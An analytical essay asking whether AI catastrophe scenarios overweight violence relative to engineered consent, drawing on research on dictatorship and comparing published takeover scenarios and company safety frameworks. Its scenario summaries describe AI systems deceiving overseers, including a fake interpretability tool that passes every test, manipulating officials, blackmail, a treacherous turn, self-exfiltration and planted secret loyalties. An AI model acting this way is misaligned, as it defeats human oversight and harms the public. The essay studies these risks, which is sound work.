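# Do AI catastrophe scenarios give too much weight to violence and too little to engineered consent?

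## What kinetic harm and engineered consent mean

Many of the AI catastrophe scenarios that researchers, AI companies and governments publish end in mass death by weapon, pathogen or cyberattack. According to a rival view, a human ruler using AI, or an AI system itself, would be more likely to gain lasting control over people by winning their support, buying their cooperation and managing their opinions, as many modern dictators do. If that view is right, people who work on AI risk are misdirecting much of their effort.

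In this field, a *threat model* describes the steps by which AI could lead to a specified harm. *Kinetic harm* is death, injury or physical destruction that results from force. The term covers gunfire, bombs, the release of a pathogen and an attack on a power grid, even one carried out by computer, but not the theft of a database. *Engineered consent* is support or acquiescence that a ruler or system deliberately produces by shaping what people believe, want or depend on. For example, a government can shape belief by hiding a failed harvest, or create dependence without deceiving anyone by paying pensions that people expect to lose if it falls.

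The word "deliberately" excludes *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence by small steps as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without anyone planning it. Silence out of fear isn't engineered consent either, because a person who keeps quiet to stay out of prison has not consented to anything. But outsiders can't easily tell fearful silence from consent, because people under dictatorships often practice *preference falsification*, stating political opinions they don't hold because their true ones are dangerous. In AI rules and company safety frameworks, *harmful manipulation* means the strategic distortion of human beliefs or behavior by AI. This covers only part of engineered consent, since the pensions distort nobody's beliefs.

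### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of engineered consent is about a century old, and the people who named it were thinking of democracies. In *Public Opinion*, the American journalist Lippmann (1922) wrote of the "manufacture of consent" and called it an old art that psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved. He thought this power came from control over facts. Officials hold the papers and attend the meetings, and they have to judge what the public should know before they release anything, so he considered every official to some degree a censor and a propagandist. During the First World War, France never published its casualty lists, and Britain, Germany and the United States spread out their reports of losses from a big battle over long periods so that nobody could form a picture of the total. Leaders managed opinion in order to go on fighting, so consent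 and violence worked together. Lippmann also noted that a politician can do favors for only so many people, and the rest, "the anonymous multitude, receive propaganda."

Bernays (1947), in *The Engineering of Consent*, later used the phrase for winning public support the way an engineer builds a bridge, by studying the situation thoroughly and then relying on science and proven methods. Bernays was a public relations adviser, and the essay reads like a manual. He advised planners to count the people, money and time available, learn the subject, fix the objective, and study why the public acts as it does and whom it listens to. They should then choose themes and create events that make news. Bernays considered all this the essence of the democratic process, but warned that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully. By that standard every election campaign engineers consent,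 so the technique alone can't be the catastrophe. Bernays assumed that leaders compete for public good will and can take people only where those people want to go. The danger starts when one side runs the only campaign and the public cannot withdraw its consent.

Herman and Chomsky (1988), in *Manufacturing Consent*, revived Lippmann's wording to describe a process that nobody needs to direct. In their "propaganda model" of the American press, news passes through five filters: concentrated, profit-seeking ownership; dependence on advertising; reliance on government and business for information; "flak", meaning complaints and pressure that discipline the media; and anticommunism as a national creed. Journalists with complete integrity can work within these filters and believe they are objective. Herman and Chomsky take one example from James Curran and Jean Seaton's history of the British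 media. In the early nineteenth century the authorities tried and failed to destroy the radical working-class press with libel prosecutions, security bonds and special taxes. Rising costs then destroyed it without anyone having to intend that result. Starting a profitable national weekly cost less than £1,000 in 1837, while starting a London daily cost about £50,000 in 1867. Consent of this kind belongs with gradual disempowerment unless some owner or official is directing it.

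The novelist Aldous Huxley directly compared engineered consent with force. In his *Brave New World* (1932), conditioning and drugs keep people content, whereas fear and punishment keep them obedient in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). In a letter of October 1949, reproduced in Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world*, Huxley told Orwell that rulers would discover within a generation that infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis were more efficient than "clubs and prisons." In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) argued that rewards work better in the long run because punishment stops unwanted behavior for a time without reducing the urge behind it.

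This is thin evidence. Huxley was extrapolating from research on animal and human behavior, and no government came to rule by hypnosis. His own description of the Soviet Union was also more mixed than his prediction. He wrote that the government controlled engineers and scientists largely with rewards, but people near the bottom mostly with punishment and the threat of it. He also considered weapons and war important. He left them out of the 1958 book for convenience and because he had discussed them before, but he asked readers to keep in mind the hydrogen bomb and the repression of the Hungarian uprising.

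### The three pillars, and what lies between violence and consent

Gerschewski (2013) later gave a more careful account in *The three pillars of stability*, which reviewed research on dictatorship going back to the 1930s and argued that stable autocracies rest on legitimation, repression and co-optation together. Legitimation guards against uprisings by ordinary citizens, repression against organized opponents who might lead them, and co-optation against defection by members of the elite.

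*Legitimation* means getting people to accept a ruler's right to rule. Gerschewski counts passive obedience and toleration as acceptance, as well as active consent. People give "specific" support in return for growth, order or welfare. They give "diffuse" support to what the regime stands for, whether an ideology, a religion, the nation or a charismatic leader. Specific support can be sincere, but it can run out. Mexicans voted for the ruling party for decades while the economy grew, but in 2000 a younger generation that had never known that growth voted it out.

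*Repression*, in the definition Gerschewski adopts, is the use or threat of physical sanctions to impose a cost on a target and deter particular activities. High-intensity repression is visible and hits well-known people or large numbers of them, as when police break up a mass demonstration or a regime jails the leader of the opposition. Low-intensity repression includes surveillance, minor harassment and the denial of jobs or education. (The last of these isn't a physical sanction at all, so the category is already wider than the definition.)

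Gerschewski uses *co-optation* to mean tying strategically important people to the regime, chiefly in the army and in business. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, uses the word more broadly, for giving a group of citizens benefits in exchange for political support. The broad sense, giving people or groups benefits in exchange for support or for staying quiet, fits engineered consent better, because a ruler can make a whole population dependent as well as a few generals. Using it changes the classification of universal welfare, which Xu counts as co-optation but Gerschewski would count as specific support.

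Engineered consent consists of legitimation and co-optation. Repression is only partly kinetic, since much of it injures nobody. *Indiscriminate repression* means inflicting violence or punishment on a population without singling out opponents. *Targeted repression* means arresting, harassing or punishing identified individuals. It can be kinetic, as when a government assassinates a dissident, or leave no one hurt, as when it jails a dissident for two days before a planned march or refuses them a passport. Neither of these last two measures wins the dissident's consent, and the jailing works by depriving the march of its organizer.

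Xu explains that rulers of stable dictatorships seldom rely on indiscriminate repression from day to day because large-scale violence can bring international sanctions, damage the economy, provoke a backlash and split the elite. Removing the few radicals who would organize a protest is less risky, but the ruler has to know who they are, and preference falsification hides them. A ruler who can't find the radicals buys off the moderates with public goods that everyone receives, so that the radicals have too few people to march with. Xu therefore expects a ruler who gains better information about individuals to arrest more people and spend less on welfare. Xu limits the argument to stable regimes that do not depend on resource revenues, and grants that a regime on the brink of collapse may still turn to mass violence.

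Targeted repression also supports persuasion. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes *informational autocracy*, a dictatorship that survives mainly by convincing the public that the ruler is competent. Such rulers still harass activists and punish journalists, but they hide the state's role because open brutality would damage their image of competence. The harassment silences people who would contradict the official story, and the rest of the public may never learn of it.

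Co-optation can involve threats too. Gerschewski describes how Burma's junta gave each senior officer a reserved domain to profit from, while collecting incriminating evidence in case an officer needed disciplining. Repression and legitimation are the hardest pillars to combine, since violence can destroy the support that the ruler is trying to build. A regime with a strong ideology may be able to justify harsh repression to its followers, but one that relies on economic performance for support needs to use milder repression. Gerschewski expects stable dictatorships to cluster around these two combinations, but says outright that the cases illustrating the theory are not systematic evidence.

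A dictator therefore chooses a mix of methods, and a good part of that mix is coercion without bloodshed. A threat model that covers only massacre and persuasion leaves out this kind of coercion.

### Stages of control, and the harm at the end

Timing also causes confusion, because different means may suit each stage of rule. A ruler, human or artificial, has to gain power, then secure it against those who could take it back, then keep it for years. Gerschewski points out that the pillars do not exist when a regime begins and take time to build, which suggests that a new ruler may have little legitimacy or patronage to draw on.

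Force and consent have come in either order. Many of the autocrats Guriev and Treisman study gained power by consent, winning an election before they subverted the institutions. Some later turned to force. The Turkish government, for example, detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt. By contrast, China's Communist Party put down the 1989 Tiananmen protests by force and then, according to Gerschewski, regained public legitimacy through economic performance, nationalism and ideology.

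Research on why dictatorships last is mostly about how rulers keep power over a population they usually need alive and working, while AI scenarios that end in a sudden takeover are about how power is gained. Someone could accept everything Huxley believed about efficient government and still expect the takeover to be bloody. Likewise, showing that a violent seizure of power is possible does not show that violence would be the way to keep it.

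The means of control are also separate from the final harm. A leader could win power by persuasion and then starve a province. An attacker could seize control with a pathogen and leave most people alive, well fed and permanently without a say. An AI system could also talk laboratory staff into making the pathogen, so that nearly every step is persuasion but the result is mass death. In his letter to Orwell, Huxley treated a large biological and atomic war as another kind of nightmare, separate from the question of how rulers govern. Anyone who counts catastrophes by type has to choose between counting means and counting harms, because the laboratory case would be classed as persuasion under the first method and as mass death under the second.

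### What it would mean to overweight violence

Whether violence gets too much weight depends on how its share of attention compares with its share of expected loss. Attention might be measured in pages, research money, safety tests or laws. Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. The comparison also has to be adjusted for how much attention helps, because a smaller danger that work can reduce may deserve more effort than a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce. Violence is *overweight* if, after that adjustment, its share of attention is larger than its share of expected loss.

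Here is a case in which every number is invented:

| | Violence | Engineered consent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 2% | 6% |
| Loss if it happens | 100 | 40 |
| Expected loss | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Share of expected loss | 45% | 55% |
| Share of attention | 80% | 20% |

Attention runs 4 to 1 in favor of violence, although consent carries the slightly larger expected loss. Write *e* for effectiveness, meaning the fraction of the expected loss that a given amount of work removes. The split is right if

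4 = (2.0 × *e* for violence) / (2.4 × *e* for consent),

and that requires work on violence to be 4 × 2.4 / 2.0 = 4.8 times as effective as work on consent. Anything less and violence is overweight.

A factor of 4.8 isn't absurd, because screening orders for dangerous DNA is a definite task, while it is much less clear what anyone should do about a ruler who is becoming genuinely popular. So neither a lopsided split of attention nor a count of scenarios that end in bloodshed proves anything by itself.

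The threshold is also very sensitive to the inputs, above all to the 40, which is a moral judgment about how bad it is for people to live on under a control they can't remove. Someone who rates that outcome at 90 gets an expected loss of 5.4 for consent and a threshold of 10.8. Someone who keeps the 40 but thinks a catastrophe by consent is only 1% likely gets a threshold of 0.8, which would justify the 4-to-1 split even if work on violence were somewhat less effective. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about dictators and still disagree about whether violence gets too much weight. The probabilities also depend on how analysts classify mixed cases, such as the catastrophe that begins with persuaded laboratory staff. An analyst who always files these under violence will raise the 2% and lower the 6%.

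The 4.8 also depends on an assumption about diminishing returns. Matching attention to adjusted expected loss is exactly right when each doubling of effort on a problem produces the same further reduction in loss. If returns never diminished, all the effort should go to the problem where an hour of work reduced loss more. With these numbers, that would be violence if work on it were more than 1.2 times as effective as work on engineered consent.

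## Force and consent in published AI catastrophe scenarios

Ten influential texts show roughly how much writers on AI risk rely on force and on consent in their scenarios. Four of them describe AI systems taking power from humanity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presents the version that many later writers respond to. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the argument into premises and gives each a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of an AI called Sable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, often month by month, and then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the company presses on with an AI it has reason to distrust, and in the "slowdown" ending it shuts that AI down and builds a safer one.

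Three texts describe a slower loss of control: Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), and Kasirzadeh's account of "accumulative" risk (2025). In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask how a small group could use AI to seize a state. The other two texts, both by people in the industry, survey the dangers of AI. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* in July.

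The sample was hand-picked for influence and variety. About half the authors set out to correct the picture of a sudden violent takeover, so the sample can't show how common violent endings are across the literature. The texts also aren't independent. Barak discusses both Sable and *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to the coup report for more on power grabs.

Ten stories also don't show what is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aren't particularly attached to theirs and that they explored many other branches. In early 2026 their group published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it. Scenario writers also need events, and a pathogen release is much easier to narrate than thirty years of contented obedience. That probably makes violent endings more common, whatever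 the writers think is most likely.

The table has a column for each of the three stages of control and one for the final harm. It includes a method only where the scenario could not continue without that method. "Force" includes the threat of force, so a robot army that never fires counts as force but does no kinetic harm. "Targeted repression" includes surveillance, and "drift" means unplanned change. The Sable row relies on Barak's summary of the book, and the Kasirzadeh row relies on *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026), a critique of gradual scenarios.

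| Scenario | Gaining power | Securing it | Keeping it | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Concealment, hacking, persuasion of a few keepers | Force | Nobody left to rule | Extinction |
| Carlsmith | Any mix | Any mix | Unspecified | Permanent disempowerment |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (Sable) | Concealment, then force that produces cooperation | Superior technology | Nobody left to rule | Extinction |
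| *AI 2027*, race | Persuasion, co-optation | Persuasion, co-optation, force in reserve | Co-optation, then force | Extinction |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Legal authority | Persuasion, co-optation | Co-optation, targeted repression, persuasion | Possibly permanent rule by a committee |
| Christiano, Part I | Drift | Drift, persuasion | Drift, persuasion | Loss of control |
| Christiano, Part II | Trust won by good behavior | Sudden breakdown, force implied | Unspecified | Loss of control, deaths left open |
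| Kulveit and colleagues | Drift | Drift, some persuasion | People have no leverage | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction |
| Kasirzadeh | Drift | Nobody in control | Nobody in control | Collapse of society |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Force or political maneuver | Force | Targeted repression | Rule by a few people |
| Amodei, on seizing power | Force, or persuasion plus targeted repression | Targeted repression, persuasion | Targeted repression, persuasion | Dictatorship, perhaps global |
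| Barak, "hot mess" | Nobody gains power | Nobody in control | Nobody in control | War between great powers |

Four of the twelve scenarios in the table end in mass killing or a major war. Another four leave open how many people die, and the remaining four end with most people alive but with little say in what happens. Excluding Carlsmith, who allows any mix of force and other means, force helps someone gain power in only three scenarios. Some of these classifications are debatable, and those matter most to whether violence gets too much weight.

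### How much persuasion comes before the killing

The race ending of *AI 2027* contains the most persuasion of the violent stories. By late 2027, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-5, answers to an Oversight Committee of company and government people. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop, makes sure none of it appears, and supplies evidence that builds trust. For example, it provides a fake tool for reading the AI's internal workings, which gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are benign. The committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy. Senior officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress start talking to it for hours a day, and it steers them by slanting its advice and arranging favors between them. People who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.

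In the race ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. People lose their jobs, but the government treats them generously, and the AI manages the transition so well that they are happy to be replaced. Meanwhile, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Despite their discomfort, the generals take humans out of the loop. The two AIs then propose a sham peace deal, under which a single "consensus" successor replaces them both but serves the AIs' goals. By the end of 2029, most people either pretend to do their jobs or live on a luxurious basic income, and they trust the AI more each week that it does not betray them. In mid-2030, the AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

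The killing comes after about two and a half years of mostly engineered consent. Until then, the only coercion Agent-5 uses on individual humans is perhaps blackmailing an especially stubborn official, and it does that only when it is extremely sure of not being caught. By 2030 the AI has captured governments and media, and most people wouldn't resist it, so it doesn't need to kill them to hold power. It kills them because they are in the way of its factories. Sorting scenarios by final harm therefore puts this one under biological weapons, even though consent is the means used in nearly all of it.

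That only partly supports the view that violence gets too much weight, because Agent-5 persuades people while it is still weak. It could plausibly attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but it holds back because humans could still shut it down, and because they have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. It then persuades them to build it an army. In this story, the AI uses persuasion to acquire force and stops persuading once it has enough. Gerschewski's stable autocrats, by contrast, already have soldiers and still seek public support from a population they need alive and working.

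The long lead-up matters for prevention, though. In the story, humans probably last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, well over two years before anyone falls ill. Better vaccines in 2030 wouldn't do much against an AI that already runs the factories and the government. Even someone who cares only about the deaths has reason to work on preventing the misplaced trust that makes them possible.

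Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-5, the superintelligence in their scenario, gaining influence through ordinary corporate politics and lobbying. They deliberately avoid claiming that it could talk anyone into anything, and argue that the plot would make sense even if it were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. Circumstances help it a lot, because the committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, China is close behind, and Agent-5's advice is excellent. This argument seems mostly right, but it slightly understates the abilities the plot requires. Agent-5's political success also depends on a fake interpretability tool that passes every test, which a lobbyist could not build.

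Bostrom's takeover scenario also has a hidden phase, but it involves much less of this kind of persuasion. The AI improves itself, conceals its aims, and may talk its keepers into giving it internet access or hack its way out. It cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn." The strike might use a weapon the AI has designed and secretly spread around the world. The public never has to accept anything because it doesn't know what is happening. Bostrom does mention that a superintelligence could instead hijack political processes or bias the flow of information, but says this might be unnecessarily slow.

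The Sable scenario is harder to classify because its engineered consent begins with an attack. In Barak's summary, the AI manipulates its own training, gets copies of itself out, and then creates a virus to make people so desperate for a cure that they hand over computing power and access to physical resources. The virus is kinetic harm on any definition, but the AI's power comes from the cooperation that follows, which people give willingly to a system they think is helping them. The table lists the scenario as force because people would not cooperate without the virus. Sable later uses robots and nanotechnology in a way that makes Earth uninhabitable for humans, so here too the final deaths come from pursuing other goals and not from the effort to hold power.

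Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability and more on a chain of systems embedded in plausible institutions. This difference also explains most of the variation in how much persuasion the stories contain. An AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful in secret has almost nobody to persuade, whereas one that grows inside a company and a government needs permission at every step. The claim that violent scenarios already include a long phase in which the AI wins trust is therefore true of *AI 2027*, true of Bostrom's scenario only if concealment counts as winning trust, and hardly true of Sable.

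The second part of Christiano's post is closer to *AI 2027*. Training can produce "greedy" patterns, meaning tendencies in an AI system to expand its own influence. For a long time, the best way for such a system to gain influence is to be useful and well behaved, so people hand over more and more control. Then a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a cascade of failures, and the systems stop cooperating when society can't manage without them. Christiano doesn't describe a battle, but if automated systems also run the armies, humans can't retake control by force, so the outcome depends on force even though nobody uses it.

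Carlsmith's argument does not depend on how AI systems gain power. It requires that they seek power in ways their designers did not intend, and that this behavior grow until humanity is permanently disempowered. The methods he lists range from hacking and making backup copies to manipulating politics, increasing human reliance on AI, and overpowering people directly. He put the probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. Both figures cover disempowerment by any method, not just violence.

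A further objection applies to every scenario in which an AI plots. Barak argues that current models fail in ways connected to the task they were given. They may exploit a narrow reading of an instruction or break a common-sense rule to finish the task, but they generally do not pretend to work on one thing while covertly pursuing another. He calls this "bounded misalignment" and admits that it may not last as models improve. If it does last, it counts equally against scenarios in which an AI secretly builds a pathogen and those in which it secretly wins the public over, since both require a hidden long-term goal. The dangers from human rulers and the dangers that nobody plans would remain.

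### Human rulers who no longer need other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a safeguard against coups by doing the jobs of the people a coup depends on. A general seizing a capital needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and a president ruling without a legislature needs police, civil servants and a country that keeps working. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or stay at home, and a coup can fail if enough of them do.

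In the simplest version, a leader fills an institution he or she already heads with AI systems that obey the leader personally, which requires no conspiracy. If military robots are required to follow the commander-in-chief and the rules barely cover unlawful orders, the commander-in-chief may have the means for a coup without having planned one.

Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. The AI would behave lawfully in every test while serving one person, and it would pass the loyalty on to the successors it helped build. By the time armies and ministries adopted those successors, the conspirators would not need to recruit anybody. *AI 2027* adds that if the official rules tell the AIs to follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive could order them to make their successors secretly obedient, and this would probably be legal.

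The coup report also describes a small group that keeps the most capable AI systems for itself. Such a group would have better strategy, weapons design and hacking than anyone trying to stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a political variant, in which the group withholds good advice from its competitors or lets them have an AI adviser that secretly works against them. The result could be a military coup, or a superficial democracy in which AIs either fake the elections or manage public opinion so well that faking them is unnecessary.

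Others in the sample see the same weak point. Barak worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter," AI officials who would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its political opponents. Amodei writes that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive present autocracies can be, because there are often things humans won't do. They disagree on the remedy. Anthropic, in its written principles for its model Claude, asks the model to avoid helping with problematic concentrations of power. Barak shares the intention but thinks relying on a model's character for this is doomed to fail, partly because a model in a classified setting has too little information to recognize a power grab. He would rather give courts, legislatures and the press strong AI of their own so they can keep up with the executive.

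It isn't obvious where this belongs in a comparison of violence with consent. In Gerschewski's terms, the ruler no longer has to co-opt the army and the bureaucracy, because machines can't defect and don't want bribes. Removing the need for elite consent is not the same as manufacturing it. Nor does it require anyone to be shot, since an army that everyone expects to win may not have to fight. The table enters the coup as force because soldiers, human or robotic, are what makes the takeover hold. (Whether a ruler who needs nobody's labor would still trouble to please the public is a separate question.)

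The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the clearest example of the problem. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over industry, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's main American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A committee of technology executives and officials then directs the country's only leading AI project. Enough members insist on a fair presidential election in 2028 that both parties get similar help from the AI. Afterwards, almost everyone has enough to live on. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations quiets much of the dissent. China's government falls in a "bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" followed by elections.

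Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly hand its power back to democratic institutions or keep it, probably forever. If it keeps power, it could do so by nonviolent or even superficially democratic means. The scenario's second ending may therefore contain the sample's best depiction of permanent rule by consent, though many readers remember the scenario for its bioweapon. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that ending their best guess at how humanity could muddle through, but they don't recommend it.

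Amodei goes furthest in treating persuasion as enough to take over a country. He lists four tools for seizing or keeping power: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck." He argues that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over countries despite nuclear deterrence, the usual answer to the threat of conquest, because there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. The argument is good if its premise holds, since deterrence needs a recognizable attack.

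Amodei expects that an AI that knew people for years could essentially brainwash many of them, perhaps most, into any desired attitude. He cites "AI psychosis" and people's attachment to AI girlfriends as evidence. Those cases show that chatbots can strongly affect some people, but not that a government could choose what a whole population believes. He also expects propaganda to work alongside repression, by keeping people loyal under treatment that most populations would rebel against.

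Even so, Amodei says we should worry "likely substantially more" about AI as a tool for seizing power than about individuals and small groups using it for destruction. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and the remedies are highly relevant to this question. Amodei wants "bright red lines" against democratic governments using mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic AI harder to rule out, since democracies need them for defense.

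Yet the most concrete defense he describes is against bioweapons. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block dangerous biological content, and for some models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of answering users. His proposals against the seizure of power are mostly for governments to carry out, such as denying chips to China, passing civil liberties laws and building an international taboo. A company can filter instructions for making a weapon, but it is much less clear what it would filter to stop a government from becoming popular by unfair means. Spending can therefore favor defenses against violence even when the person in charge worries more about something else.

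### Losing control without anyone taking it

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario with no ruler. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. If AI does the work and the thinking, these systems will no longer need people, and deliberate steering will get weaker too.

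The economy is their most detailed case. US consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and buyers have money mainly because they do useful work themselves. When AI replaces workers, money stops flowing mainly to people, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

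Four pressures push firms and workers toward automation. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that hand decisions to faster systems. AI can be copied for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Regulation burdens human labor with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll costs but barely affects AI. Once people expect a task to be automated, they stop training for it, which makes automation more necessary.

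Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. People stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. Standard measures such as GDP would look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. This could kill as many people as a weapon could, but it involves neither force nor deception, so a count limited to kinetic harm and engineered consent will misclassify it or leave it out.

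In Jedlička's summary of the argument, a flood of AI-generated content changes which ideas spread through culture, and some of it may succeed by exploiting human weaknesses. The state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, and citizens no longer take any real part in it. Kulveit and colleagues identify tax revenue as one cause. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labor it no longer taxes, while AI gives it unprecedented influence over how they think and behave.

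Each system also weakens the others' defenses. For example, voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape policy and public opinion, and then earn more. This involves some engineered consent, since a company that pays to change public opinion does so on purpose. But no one has to aim at the final result, and the argument would still work if every company lobbied only for its next quarter's profits.

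Christiano described a related process in the first part of his post. Machine learning gets better at achieving what people can measure. A system can learn to reduce the number of reported crimes, or to raise the share of people who say they are satisfied with their lives, without preventing crimes or improving lives. Over time the measures reflect reality less accurately, and people find this harder to notice. Citizens may be surrounded by skilled manipulation that no person designed, which is why the table lists both drift and persuasion.

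Jedlička describes Kasirzadeh's scenario as a build-up of less severe harms: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital security and biosecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Together they erode a society's resilience until a chain of events causes it to collapse permanently. The scenario does not clearly support the view that consent matters more than violence, because it includes both manipulation and biological threats, and neither causes the collapse alone.

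In August 2026, Jedlička criticized both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for drawing only superficially on social science and leaving out social processes that could change the course of events. Jedlička argues that both treat technology as the main actor, assume that feedback only makes things worse, and depict a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition." Jedlička finds this implausible because people react to what they believe a technology will do to them, not only to what it has already done. When customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its books were sound. Fear of AI could likewise set off political conflict long before the machines are good enough to justify it. Jedlička calls such a break, caused by the expected approach of very advanced AI, a "social singularity."

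A fuller account would include several processes that Jedlička names. People interpret AI in competing ways and form movements for and against it. Early choices become hard to reverse, and countries adopt AI at different speeds. Some people grow attached to AI systems, while others feel pressured and resist. Any of these processes could slow, reverse or redirect the slide.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate resistance, and answer that each system weakens the others' defenses. They also expect those who resist the pressure to use AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. This second argument is more convincing for firms than for voters. A company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, whereas a country that taxes or restricts automation may just grow more slowly for a while. The country could suffer more severely from military competition,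 but that would need a separate argument.

Barak makes nearly the same point about the fear of a "permanent underclass." He thinks such an outcome is untenable as long as democracy survives, because dislike of AI is a rare issue that unites American voters of both parties. *AI 2027* includes more opposition than the gradual accounts do. A whistleblower leaks a memo, the public turns on OpenBrain, Congress issues subpoenas, and in one branch of the story the pressure helps produce a 6–4 vote to slow down.

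Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and says that the historical comparisons are mainly heuristic. But the critique does show that before the gradual accounts could count as evidence about force and consent, they would need to describe how the people and companies that profit from AI would respond to a large movement against it. Those people and companies could persuade its members, pay them off, arrest the organizers or send in troops. A scenario without opposition looks peaceful because nobody in it has to make that choice.

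Barak guesses that if AI goes wrong, it will be through what he calls a "hot mess," a combination of many causes with no single culprit. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the construction of data centers. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to national security and the labs' own research. China begins its own secret push, and the two countries race as the United States and the Soviet Union raced for the hydrogen bomb, until one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Nobody in this scenario engineers anyone's consent, and the events that lead toward war begin with a public backlash against AI.

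## What company safety frameworks and laws count as catastrophe

Scenario writers can include any danger, but AI companies test new models mainly for a short list of dangers. Large developers publish this list in a safety framework, which names the worst risks from their most capable ("frontier") models and explains how they will manage them. For most of these risks, the company sets *capability thresholds*. One threshold might be the ability to give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. Staff test models against the thresholds before release, and the company will launch a model that reaches one only with stronger safeguards. Staff may still study a risk that has no threshold, but no test result for that risk can delay a launch.

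### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and then listed it again

OpenAI used to assess new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, an ability that might help someone swing an election or run a very effective propaganda campaign. It stopped in April 2025 when it revised its Preparedness Framework, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict using its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. The revised framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). It also has research categories for risks that need further work, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, but persuasion is in neither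 group.

Several critics objected to the change. Oren Etzioni, whose organization TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would lower the priority of risks just as models began to approach them. But a safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found the change reasonable, saying that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer category than help with a chemical attack or a hack.

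OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation, which gets one paragraph. In cyber offense, for example, a Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public resources do, while a Tier 3 model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but not yet for manipulation.

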